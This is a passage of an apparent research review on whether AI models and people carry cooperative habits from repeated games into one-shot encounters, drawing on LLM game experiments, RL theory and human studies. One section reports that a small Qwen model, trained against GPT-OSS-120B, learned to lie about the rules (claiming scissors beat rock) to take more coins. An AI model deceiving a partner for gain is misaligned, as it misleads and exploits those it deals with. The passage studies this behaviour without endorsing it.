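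A model's response can also depend on wording. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six older models the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma in two versions. One prompt set the length at one round, and the other set the probability of continuing after each round at 0. The models cooperated 16% of the time in the first version and 33% in the second. In the human experiment that the researchers copied, the figures were 10% and 9%.

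Two models accounted for nearly all of the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 25% to 62.5%. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 12.5% to 3%, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in either version. The two Claude models seem to have reacted to the mention of continuation rather than to its probability, which was zero. Raising that probability had little effect on the group. At δ of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, the six models cooperated 33%, 38% and 38% of the time, while people cooperated 9%, 27% and 38% of the time.

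### What happens as the future shrinks

An agent that maximises its points needn't respond to every change in δ, only to whether δ is above the threshold at which cooperation starts to earn more than defection. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, that threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, or 2/3 for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to be a permanent defector. They varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 and found that it made little difference to how well repetition worked. This is what we would expect from such an agent, because the whole range is above both thresholds. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested values from 0.70 to 0.95 in a game with a threshold of 1/3. Cooperation didn't rise steadily with δ, and for most models it was near its highest at about 0.925. That is hard to explain as careful calculation, but the study doesn't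 show what those models would do with δ close to zero.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did cross the threshold in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*. They entered Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Before every move, they told the model the chance that the match would end after that round and instructed it to maximise its total score. The payoffs were 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, so the threshold was 1/2.

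| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed below the threshold, as a points-maximiser's should. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative there, even though cooperating no longer maximised points. Payne and Alloui-Cros call its play in the short matches unconditional cooperation, but it defected five times after a partner had exploited it. It looked more like a tit-for-tat player whose matches usually ended before it could retaliate.

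In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end but chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust" if the match went on. That answer might well come from a habit carried over from longer dealings, or from imitating the many human texts that recommend building trust. The evidence is also thin, since the researchers ran each tournament once and GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions in the short matches before higher-scoring agents displaced it. Those matches still had a one-in-four chance of another round, so they were nearly, but not quite, one-shot encounters.

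### The last of ten rounds

A known final round removes the remaining chance of meeting again. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The cooperation games ran for ten rounds, and the prompt gave that number in advance. In such experiments, 10% to 20% of people typically still cooperate in the last round.

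The models fell into distinct groups. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. This is close to the strategy that earned 31 points against tit-for-tat in the example above. It shows that a model can cooperate for most of a relationship and still stop when cooperation no longer benefits it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in about 57% of last rounds.

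Affonso suggests that the Opus models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. The study can't rule out the simpler possibility that they don't apply backward induction to such choices. Opus 4.6's responses to its partners make that more plausible. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if six in ten of its opponents had just cooperated. The fall in cooperation from the first round to the last could then be due entirely to the opponents' defections rather than to the approaching end.

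The newest Claude and Gemini models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and permanent defection, and Affonso ran each combination once. The large difference between Gemini and Claude in round ten is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages would probably change with different opponents.

Both Affonso's study and *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude cooperated roughly 70% of the time and Gemini 57%, but both consistently defected in *CoopEval*'s single-round games. We would expect this difference from agents that adjust to each encounter. However, the prompts, payoffs and opponents also differed, so the number of rounds may not fully explain it.

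### How post-training changes the response

Developers usually train a model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it further on preferences or rewards. Researchers call the last two stages post-training. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages in seven families of open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas, both as single decisions and over 200 rounds.

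The researchers' main finding is that post-training made models react more strongly to past rounds. When models could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point on average in models that had only been pretrained, by 8 points after fine-tuning on examples, and by 11 after preference or reward training. This supports the idea that behaviour depends on the prompt, but a payoff-maximising agent in a single encounter would be reacting to future consequences rather than past rounds.

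Liu and colleagues separately tested how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation. They gave each model the same invented record of earlier play, or no record, and asked for one decision in round 41. One version of the prompt said this was the final round. The other said that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the model's action would be shown in future rounds, and it told the model to maximise long-run points. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower cooperation was with the second version, in four of the seven games.

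| Game | Trained on text only | Fine-tuned on examples | Preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting one's use of a shared resource | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Public goods game | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Trust game | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |

The shared-resource game fits the view that models adapt, and their response to the prospect of another round grows with each stage of training. The other games don't fit it well. In the public goods game, a likely next round raised cooperation in models fine-tuned on examples but lowered it in models with preference or reward training. The reversal may be chance, since the 3.9-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 6.8 points between model families. But even if the true effects are zero, these models hardly distinguished a last round from one almost certain to be followed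 by another, which contradicts the view's premise.

Another experiment, by Liu and colleagues, bears on retaliation. They told models that they were playing the last round of a public goods game, and either showed them real records from earlier games or hid the records. In the last round, keeping one's money earns more whatever the others did before, so a model maximising its points would have no use for the record. Seeing it lowered contributions by 16 points in models fine-tuned on examples and by 12 in those with preference or reward training. This is consistent with models punishing past behaviour even when punishment can no longer change anything, although the effect varied enormously between model families. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may have contributed to the difference. Even if the models were retaliating, they were responding to behaviour described in the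 prompt. Evidence of a retaliatory habit stored in the weights would have to come from encounters with a partner who has no record.

Training also affected one-shot and repeated behaviour differently. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one person's effort is enough to benefit everyone, models with preference or reward training volunteered 2.7 points more often than models from the preceding stage in single decisions, but 7.3 points less often over 200 rounds. The difference between single and repeated decisions shifted in the same direction in all seven model families. If each model had a single level of cooperativeness, training should have moved both rates in the same direction. However, these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the view discussed here concerns capable ones.

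### What a response to the horizon can establish

A model can adjust strongly to the length of a game and still carry over a disposition from training. Suppose one copy of a model trains on long repeated games and another on single rounds. The first cooperates 80% of the time when a prompt describes a long game and 50% when it describes a single round. The second cooperates 60% and 30% of the time. Both lower their cooperation by 30 percentage points, as a sensible agent should, but the first still cooperates 20 points more in a single round with a stranger. An experimenter who tested only one copy could not detect this carry-over.

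Near-total defection leaves little room for such a gap. The single-round results of Tewolde and colleagues are therefore the best evidence for the view that capable agents adapt. Whatever repeated interaction went into training those models, they almost never cooperated in an explicitly described game with an explicit goal. But results like these can't reveal a habit of defecting, because a model that already defects in every single-round game would look the same whether or not repeated training had made it less cooperative.

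It is harder to explain why a model's play does not change with the horizon. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in very short matches could come from a default learned in repeated interactions, but it could also come from a habit copied from human writing, training to be agreeable, concern for the other player, or a failure to work out what a 75% chance of ending implies. None of these experiments varied how much repeated interaction a model had been through, so they cannot separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues' comparison of stages comes closest, but the stages differ in far more than the amount of repeated play.

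What the model knew also matters. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had models play a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. The first release of the paper compared the results with backward induction, which predicts defection in every round. The corrected version withdraws that comparison because the prompt showed the current round number but gave no information about when the game would end. Models that cooperated in 89% to 95% of rounds, right up to the fifteenth, had not been told that it was the last, so their cooperation doesn't show that they overlooked the end of the game. With these payoffs and a partner who answers defection with permanent defection, cooperating is reasonable for any player who thinks another round is at least as likely as not.

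If an experimenter stops after one round without having told the model, the model has to guess whether the encounter is one-shot, and it may reasonably guess that it isn't. Agents at work will often be in this position. An agent asked to sell a bicycle, for example, probably won't be told whether the buyer will come back, leave a review or tell anyone how the sale went. Even an agent that adjusts perfectly to how long an interaction will last must then estimate that length, and a model trained only on long interactions may expect every buyer to return.

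## The view that training instils whatever its rewards and cues taught

On a third view of carry-over, repetition has no fixed effect. A model trained entirely on long games can still learn to defect. What it learns depends on which moves training credits for a good score and on how its partners respond. Whether it then behaves the same way with a stranger depends on which features of the training games its behaviour came to rely on.

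### How far ahead the reward reaches

Suppose a model trains against a tit-for-tat partner in an endless game with the payoffs from the first section. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for each round of delay, so a point two rounds away counts as γ² of a point now. A model that always cooperates collects 3/(1 − γ), and one that always defects collects 4 + γ/(1 − γ). These are the sums from the first section, except that γ, which the developer chooses, replaces the continuation probability δ, which is part of the game. Cooperation therefore scores higher only if γ is above 1/3.

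If the game also ends at random, a reward k rounds away arrives with probability δᵏ and is discounted by a factor of γᵏ, so its weight is (γδ)ᵏ. Training then favours cooperation only if γδ > 1/3. With δ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the product is 0.3, so training favours defection, even though a player who valued every point equally would cooperate with tit-for-tat in that game.

At γ = 0, the algorithm scores each move only by the points from that round, so the model is in effect training on one-shot games, even if it plays the same partner for a thousand rounds. Defecting earns one more point whatever the partner does, so this scoring favours defection. If the model later defected against a stranger, that would not show that it had adapted to a one-shot encounter, because it would have defected against a permanent partner too.

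A learner could also mix cooperation and defection. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) derives the best reply to tit-for-tat for any payoffs. With the payoffs used here, mixing doesn't change the threshold of 1/3. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 5 instead of 4, steady cooperation is best only when γ is above 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and below 1/4 it is to always defect.

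The learner still has to discover this by trial and error. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* considers a beginner that still picks each move half the time and faces a tit-for-tat "teacher". Looking one round ahead, the beginner expects 1.5 + 3.5γ points from cooperating and 2.5 + 0.5γ from defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected score when 3γ > 1, the same threshold as before.

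Learners sometimes need to give future rewards more weight (a higher γ) to cooperate with less helpful partners. In the simulations in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), learners on a grid played neighbours who were also learning, and cooperation was negligible whenever γ was 0.7 or lower.

### Why the partner matters

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x after the model cooperates, and with probability y after it defects. Defecting gains the model 1 point now, and the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to it in the next round. Cooperating therefore pays only if

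3γ(x − y) > 1, or γ(x − y) > 1/3.

For tit-for-tat, x − y is 1, which gives the earlier threshold. At γ = 0.9, the partner has to be at least 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the model cooperates than after it defects. A partner who cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what the model does has an x − y of zero, so training against that partner teaches the model to defect, however long the game and however high γ.

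When both players are learning, neither starts out as a reliable reciprocator. Usui and Ueda found that permanent defection by both is stable at every value of the discount factor γ. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018), learners in a linked pair of prisoner's dilemmas reached a high-scoring mixture of cooperation and defection when γ was above a critical value, but only from some starting behaviours. From a uniformly random start, they did not reach it at any γ.

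Weis and colleagues varied the partners but not the game. Their agents were small networks, not language models, and played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, and had to work out from the play which kind of partner it faced. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents ended up defecting against each other. Short-sightedness is unlikely to have caused the defection, since their standard algorithm used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and the threshold for sustaining cooperation with their payoffs was 1/2.

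Their explanation is that an agent facing unknown partners has to adapt during the game, so a partner can extort it by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When both agents try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game and became more cooperative later. Agents that learned to cooperate this way might therefore not be generous to a stranger, though the researchers did not test that.

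Agents that learn by playing copies of themselves can end up cooperating. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), simple learners with a discount factor (γ) of 0.6 moved from constant defection to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes learners that cooperate without remembering earlier rounds. Two players decide whether to invest in a shared pool, and if the pool grows fast enough, they cooperate much of the time, with spells of defection. Without memory of each other's moves, they can't be retaliating. Such a learner would play its usual mixture of cooperation and defection with a stranger but would not be ready to punish, whereas a tit-for-tat player with the same cooperation rate in long games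 would open by cooperating and be ready to punish.

### Greedy and reciprocal language models

The best evidence on language models comes from Piche and colleagues, although they tested only repeated play. They used three games of ten rounds each:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator paid 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. Each player asks for a number of each item, and if they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
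- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests, and see each other's hands afterwards.

In both splitting games, the players do best over time if each lets the other have what the other values more.

In ordinary multi-agent training, the algorithm updates each model using only that model's own score. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way, and in every game the models ended at the payoffs of greedy play. Starting out cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma did not prevent this. The condition on x − y suggests that a model that cooperates often but hardly reacts to its partner's moves makes defection profitable for the copy it trains against. This is only a possible explanation,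 because they did not measure how much the untrained models reacted. Heavy discounting is a poor explanation, since their γ for the prisoner's dilemma was 0.9, well above the 2/3 that these payoffs require. The known length of the games is also a poor explanation, because they found no difference when they trained with games of random length.

The greedy models lied only when they gained from it. In Trust-and-Split, models trained against copies of themselves reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other player was going to ask for everything too. Piche and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat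 rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and its score fell as the Qwen model's rose. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

Piche and colleagues also tried a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result from the same position. Ordinary training makes a move more probable in proportion to the model's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

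A₁ + βγ × (the model's advantages in earlier rounds) × A₂.

Here A₂ is the partner's advantage in the current round, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum over earlier rounds gives less weight to older ones. The effect of the extra term depends on how the model has fared so far:

| | The move helps the partner | The move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for the model | More probable | Less probable |
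| Earlier rounds went badly for the model | Less probable | More probable |

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the model and 3 for the partner, β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and there has been one earlier round. If that round went 2 points better than average for the model, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 2.43. The total is 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier round went 2 points worse than average, the total is −3.43, and training makes cooperation less likely. The algorithm uses the partner's scores to calculate this total during training, but the finished model can act without them.

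Qwen models trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points a round against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 3. With β set to zero and everything else unchanged, they averaged 1.0, the payoff for constant defection. Both groups played games of the same length with the same γ, so repetition can't account for the difference. This is the clearest evidence for the view that rewards, rather than repetition, determine what a model learns.

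Trust-and-Split can be used to compare three ways of crediting reward. Scores are averages per round, and a pair can earn at most 50 each.

| What the training rewarded | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' scores added together | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| The model's own score, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Models trained on the combined score cooperated almost perfectly but were easy to exploit. Those trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated less fully and lost little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points a round to their partners' 37.1. Advantage Alignment is also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

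Ordinary training can produce cooperation too, if the partner reciprocates. Piche and colleagues used it to train a new model against a fixed model that had been trained with Advantage Alignment, and the new model learned to cooperate.

If these dispositions carried over unchanged to a one-shot encounter with a stranger, the greedy models would defect and the reciprocating models, which open with cooperation, would cooperate.

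### What the reward leaves open

Even a full description of the training games doesn't determine what either kind of model would do in a single round. The training objective averages reward over the situations that come up in training. If every episode has ten rounds, a prompt that announces a single round never comes up, so the model's answer to it has no effect on the objective.

Suppose a model has learned to cooperate in the first round of every ten-round game, and the cooperative option was always labelled A. Several rules would have produced the same moves and score.

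| What the model learned | In a game described as a single round | In the sale of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A first | Chooses A, whatever it now stands for | No effect |
| Open generously with any partner | Cooperates | Mentions the slipping gears |
| Open generously if more rounds will follow | Defects | Depends on whether it expects to deal with the buyer again |

A model with a lasting default opens generously with any partner, whereas a capable, self-interested agent would check whether further rounds will follow. The case for a lasting default rests on the assumption that training finds the simplest rule, but which rule is simplest depends on what the model already represents. A language model trained on many accounts of one-shot and repeated games may already represent the difference between them, in which case a rule that depends on that difference is only slightly harder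 to learn.

Situations that are merely rare in training cause a similar problem. In one of Usui and Ueda's simulations, a learner with a γ of 0.2 played a partner who defects forever after the first defection. Constant defection was the better choice, but the learner learned to cooperate for as long as both had cooperated. It could betray a cooperating partner only once per game, so it had too little experience to learn what betrayal was worth. When the researchers made the partner err 1% of the time, cooperation could resume, so the learner got more practice and learned to defect.

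This view allows for all these outcomes, so it could explain any result after the fact. It can still be tested, because it predicts that changing the rewards, the partners or the surface features of the games, while keeping the number of rounds the same, should change how the trained model treats strangers. If long games made models more generous to strangers under all of these changes, the view would be wrong.

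### Which features win

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal agents pursue when their training reward is consistent with more than one. They trained agents to reach an object in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, so when the goal was a red cross, an agent that sought red things earned the same reward as one that sought crosses. After training, they put two objects in each maze, often in new combinations, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They compared 108 agents, 12 trained on a single goal and 96 on two goals in succession, across 276 pairs of objects.

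The agents chose consistently in these new mazes. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond pursued red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Both had trained under the same rewards, so the difference came from which features the network learned more readily.

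Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

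Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. If the goal then changes to a red cross, that object starts at 0.5 because it is red, so further training adds only 0.25 each to red and cross. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25, whereas training on the red cross alone would have given cross 0.5.

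In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which is consistent with the red-cross agent following shape and the red-diamond agent following colour. A version based only on the last stage of training predicted the agents' choices much less accurately. A version that included both stages but not their order predicted them nearly as well as the full model.

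If language models learn in a similar way, a model that already tends to help any partner might score well in long games without learning to check whether more rounds will follow. The games would strengthen its general helpfulness, and it would then be generous to strangers too. A disposition learned in long games might also survive later training on tasks that involve no other party, but it might not survive training that penalises it. In the two-stage training described here, the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so a leftover preference for them did not reduce the agent's reward. Where training did penalise an earlier tendency, as when Piche and colleagues' models lost points by cooperating, the tendency disappeared.

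The maze experiments differ greatly from a negotiation between language models. Brown and Young used one small image-processing network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. The agents had no partners and faced no social dilemma, so the study did not test one-shot behaviour after repeated interaction. The preference for shape over colour probably reflects how such networks process images, and it doesn't indicate whether a language model would respond more to the word "stranger", the labels on the options or the number of rounds. Colour and shape are also simple features whose values roughly add up, which may not be true of trust. A language model can also read that an encounter will happen only once, whereas the maze agents could not be told that their goal had changed. The study does show that agents trained under the same rewards can generalise in different but consistent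 ways, and that earlier training can influence how they generalise, but only experiments on language models can establish which features affect a language model's behaviour.

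## Whether people carry habits from repeated games into one-shot games

The social heuristics hypothesis and the most direct tests of carry-over are both about people. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, people who had played long repeated games were afterwards more generous to strangers than people who had played short ones. Other researchers have also found that earlier interactions affect how people treat strangers, but their results differ on which behaviours change and for how long.

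### Long games, short games and strangers

The first experiment took place at Harvard in 2012, with 96 people in six sessions. In three sessions, δ, the chance that a game continued for another round, was 7/8. Exploiting a cooperator paid 5 units, mutual cooperation 4, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0, so cooperation could earn more than defection at any δ above (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. In the other three sessions, δ was 1/8 and exploiting a cooperator paid 6, which raised the threshold to (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. Each group played just over fifty rounds, divided into 10 games for the long-game group and 45 for the short-game group. Of those 45 games, 36 ended after a single round, so the short-game group was practising something close to one-shot encounters.

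Participants cooperated in about 71% of rounds in the long games and 15% in the short ones. To offset the higher earnings from cooperation, the long-game group started with 40 units and the short-game group with 150. This slightly overcorrected. The long-game group finished with an average of 206 units (just under $7), compared with 231 for the short-game group, so having more money can't explain any greater generosity it showed afterwards.

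Participants then read that each remaining game would last exactly one round and that their partners would be anonymous. They made a decision for every role in four games and saw no results until the end, when one game was randomly chosen for payment.

| Decision in a one-shot game | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: share given away | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Public goods game: share contributed | 39.5% | 26.2% |
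| Trust game: share of the tripled money returned | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Ultimatum game: share offered | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Trust game: participants who sent their money | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Ultimatum game: smallest share accepted | 21.5% | 25.6% |

Only the differences in the first four rows are statistically significant. Earlier play had the largest effect in games where givers could get nothing in return. Ultimatum offers hardly changed, perhaps because even a selfish proposer has to offer enough to avoid rejection.

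### Preferences or expectations

In the trust game, the long-game group expected receivers to return 48 units, and the other group expected 33. These expectations were accurate, since receivers in the two groups chose to return about 51 and 33. But expectations about a partner's choice can't explain giving in the dictator game, where the partner makes no choice. They also can't explain how much receivers returned in the trust game, because a receiver's decision takes effect only if the sender has already sent the money.

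Someone who has just met many cooperators may still assume that the next stranger is kind, and give more for that reason. Peysakhovich and Rand point out that a receiver in the trust game has less to guess about than a dictator, because the sender has just been generous. If guesses about character explained the results, earlier play should have affected receivers less than dictators. The effects were similar, at 11.6 and 13.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence because the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect on receivers could be about 9 points smaller than the effect on dictators.

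The online version of the experiment is a better test. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, 237 participants played four repeated games and then divided 80 cents between themselves and a stranger. They knew that this stranger had not played the earlier games and would get no other money. Participants gave the stranger 27.4% of the money after cooperative games and 16.5% after uncooperative ones.

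In this version, both groups had the same δ of 0.8 and the same payoffs, and differed only in their partners. One group met four players who had chosen tit-for-tat, and the other met four who had chosen permanent defection. The first group came to cooperate in about 75% of rounds and the second in 18%. Since both groups played equally long games, repetition alone can't explain why one group was more generous to strangers. The difference came from how the partners behaved, which determined which moves earned more. This is what we would expect if people, like models on the third view, learn whatever their interactions reward.

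In the online version, the more generous group had also earned more, and Peysakhovich and Rand describe no adjustment for this. Over the 21 rounds, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat partners earned $1.05, while steady defection against permanent defectors earned 42 cents. The 63-cent difference is large compared with the 80 cents being divided. Wealth is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because in the laboratory the more generous group had less money, but it may have enlarged the online difference.

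Mood is another possible cause, since people whose partners have repeatedly let them down may feel less inclined to give. Peysakhovich and Rand asked participants about their mood in three sessions of the first experiment. The long-game group averaged 3.45 out of 5 and the short-game group 3.29. Adjusting for mood did not shrink the difference in generosity. But participants answered only after the one-shot games, when any bad mood from the earlier stage could have passed.

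In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) separated preferences from expectations more directly. In their main experiment, 272 students in Zurich and Maastricht played two public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, in fixed groups of four. For some groups, one game had a rule that anyone who contributed less than a set minimum lost all their earnings from that game in that round. The other game had no such rule, and comparison groups played both games without it. Everyone then played single-round public goods games without the rule, first with their old group and later with people they had not met before.

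In the single-round games, participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 points. Because each question specified that average, the answers didn't depend on what participants expected others to do. Participants who had played under a minimum-contribution rule committed to larger contributions towards strangers than the comparison groups did, whether the experimenters had imposed the minimum or the groups had voted on it. They also expected strangers to contribute more. Both preferences and expectations therefore seem to have changed.

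### Trust and retaliation

Repeated play had less effect on trust than on generosity. In Peysakhovich and Rand's first experiment, somewhat more of the long-game group sent their money in the trust game, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On average, neither group expected to get back the 50 units a sender gave up, so a typical participant would have expected to lose money by sending it.

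Other experiments give similar results. Peysakhovich and Rand report that Bohnet and Huck (2004) found no difference in one-shot trust games between people who had previously played repeated trust games and people who had met a new partner each time. There was some evidence that having had a reputation system reduced trust after it was removed. Bohnet and Baytelman (2007) found that fixed repetition made people more trusting almost entirely by changing what they expected, and may have weakened any trust that did not depend on expected gain. The American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021), which summarises the published version of Engl and colleagues' study, reports that participants who had played under a rule gave more in later one-off public goods games but were no more trusting in trust games.

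Peysakhovich and Rand asked participants in all their experiments how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that most people can be trusted. Those from the cooperative games averaged about 3.3 and the others about 2.8. But Peysakhovich and Rand note that in earlier research, answers to this question better predicted how trustworthy people were than how trusting they were. The survey is therefore consistent with the game results, in which cooperative experience made people treat strangers better but did not clearly make them more willing to take a risk on them.

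To study punishment, Peysakhovich and Rand ran a second experiment with 122 other people, who played about forty rounds of long or short games. Participants then acted as observers who could pay to reduce a stranger's earnings based on how the stranger had treated someone else. Each unit an observer spent reduced those earnings by 5. The long-game group spent about 27% more than the short-game group on punishing completely selfish behaviour, but only about a third as much on punishing cooperative behaviour, so the long games had not made people more punitive in general.

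Retaliation on one's own behalf showed no such change. In a public goods game with punishment, where low contributors reduce everyone's earnings, the two groups punished about equally when someone had contributed less than they had. Weak evidence suggested that the short-game group punished high contributors more. In the first experiment's ultimatum game, the long-game group was no more willing to reject a low offer than the short-game group. The long-game group had had many opportunities to answer a defection with a defection, while the short-game group had had hardly any. If practice in retaliating carried over to strangers, the long-game group should have retaliated more in both games.

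Even the result on third-party punishment may have a simpler cause. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 online participants play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Some groups faced no penalties. In the others, each player had a 5% to 20% chance of being inspected each round, and inspected players were fined if they had contributed less than the maximum. Everyone then played a dictator game and a punishment game, in random order, with new partners. Experience of fines did not increase punishment overall, only among participants who had played the dictator game first. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed that increase to these participants giving more in the dictator game.

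In Peysakhovich and Rand's second experiment, everyone chose how to act in a game before deciding how to punish others in it. Participants who had just given generously might have punished stinginess to be consistent, or because it looked worse by comparison. If so, repeated play affected punishment only by first making people more generous. Having people decide on punishment first would test this, and the participants in Stagnaro and colleagues' study who did so showed no effect.

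### How large the effect is

In the dictator game, participants gave more after cooperative experience than after uncooperative experience. The difference was 13 percentage points in Peysakhovich and Rand's laboratory, 11 in their online version and 7 in Stagnaro and colleagues' study, where participants gave 32.4% after playing with fines and 25.3% after playing without them. These are large effects for such brief experience, as Peysakhovich and Rand's participants had spent less than 20 minutes on the repeated games.

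The laboratory results are less certain than one would expect from the number of participants, because Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to long or short games, and people in the same session influenced one another. In the second experiment, for example, persistent defectors drove down cooperation in two of the long-game sessions. The first experiment had only three sessions of each kind. Six sessions can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if the treatment had no effect, the three long-game sessions would be the three most generous one time in 20. Peysakhovich and Rand report a chance of less than one in a thousand for their main result, using a calculation that allows for influence within sessions, but such corrections are unreliable with only six sessions. The online version avoids this problem because its participants played against strategies that other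 people had chosen in advance, so they could not affect one another.

Engl and colleagues' results are a useful separate check because Rand was also an author of Stagnaro and colleagues' study. In the game without a rule, groups that had a rule in the other game contributed over 3 points more per round, out of a possible 20, than the comparison groups. This was 30% to 40% as large as the rule's effect in the game it governed. The effect on strangers was less consistent. Groups that had voted on their minimum contributed more to strangers than the comparison groups, but the increase was not statistically significant in groups with an imposed minimum or in either of two follow-up treatments with another 192 participants.

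The studies also differ in whose behaviour changed. In Stagnaro and colleagues' dictator game, more people gave something, but those who gave did not give significantly more. In Engl and colleagues' game without a rule, people who would have contributed anyway contributed more, while the share contributing nothing hardly changed. If a single habit of cooperation explained both results, we would expect them to be more alike.

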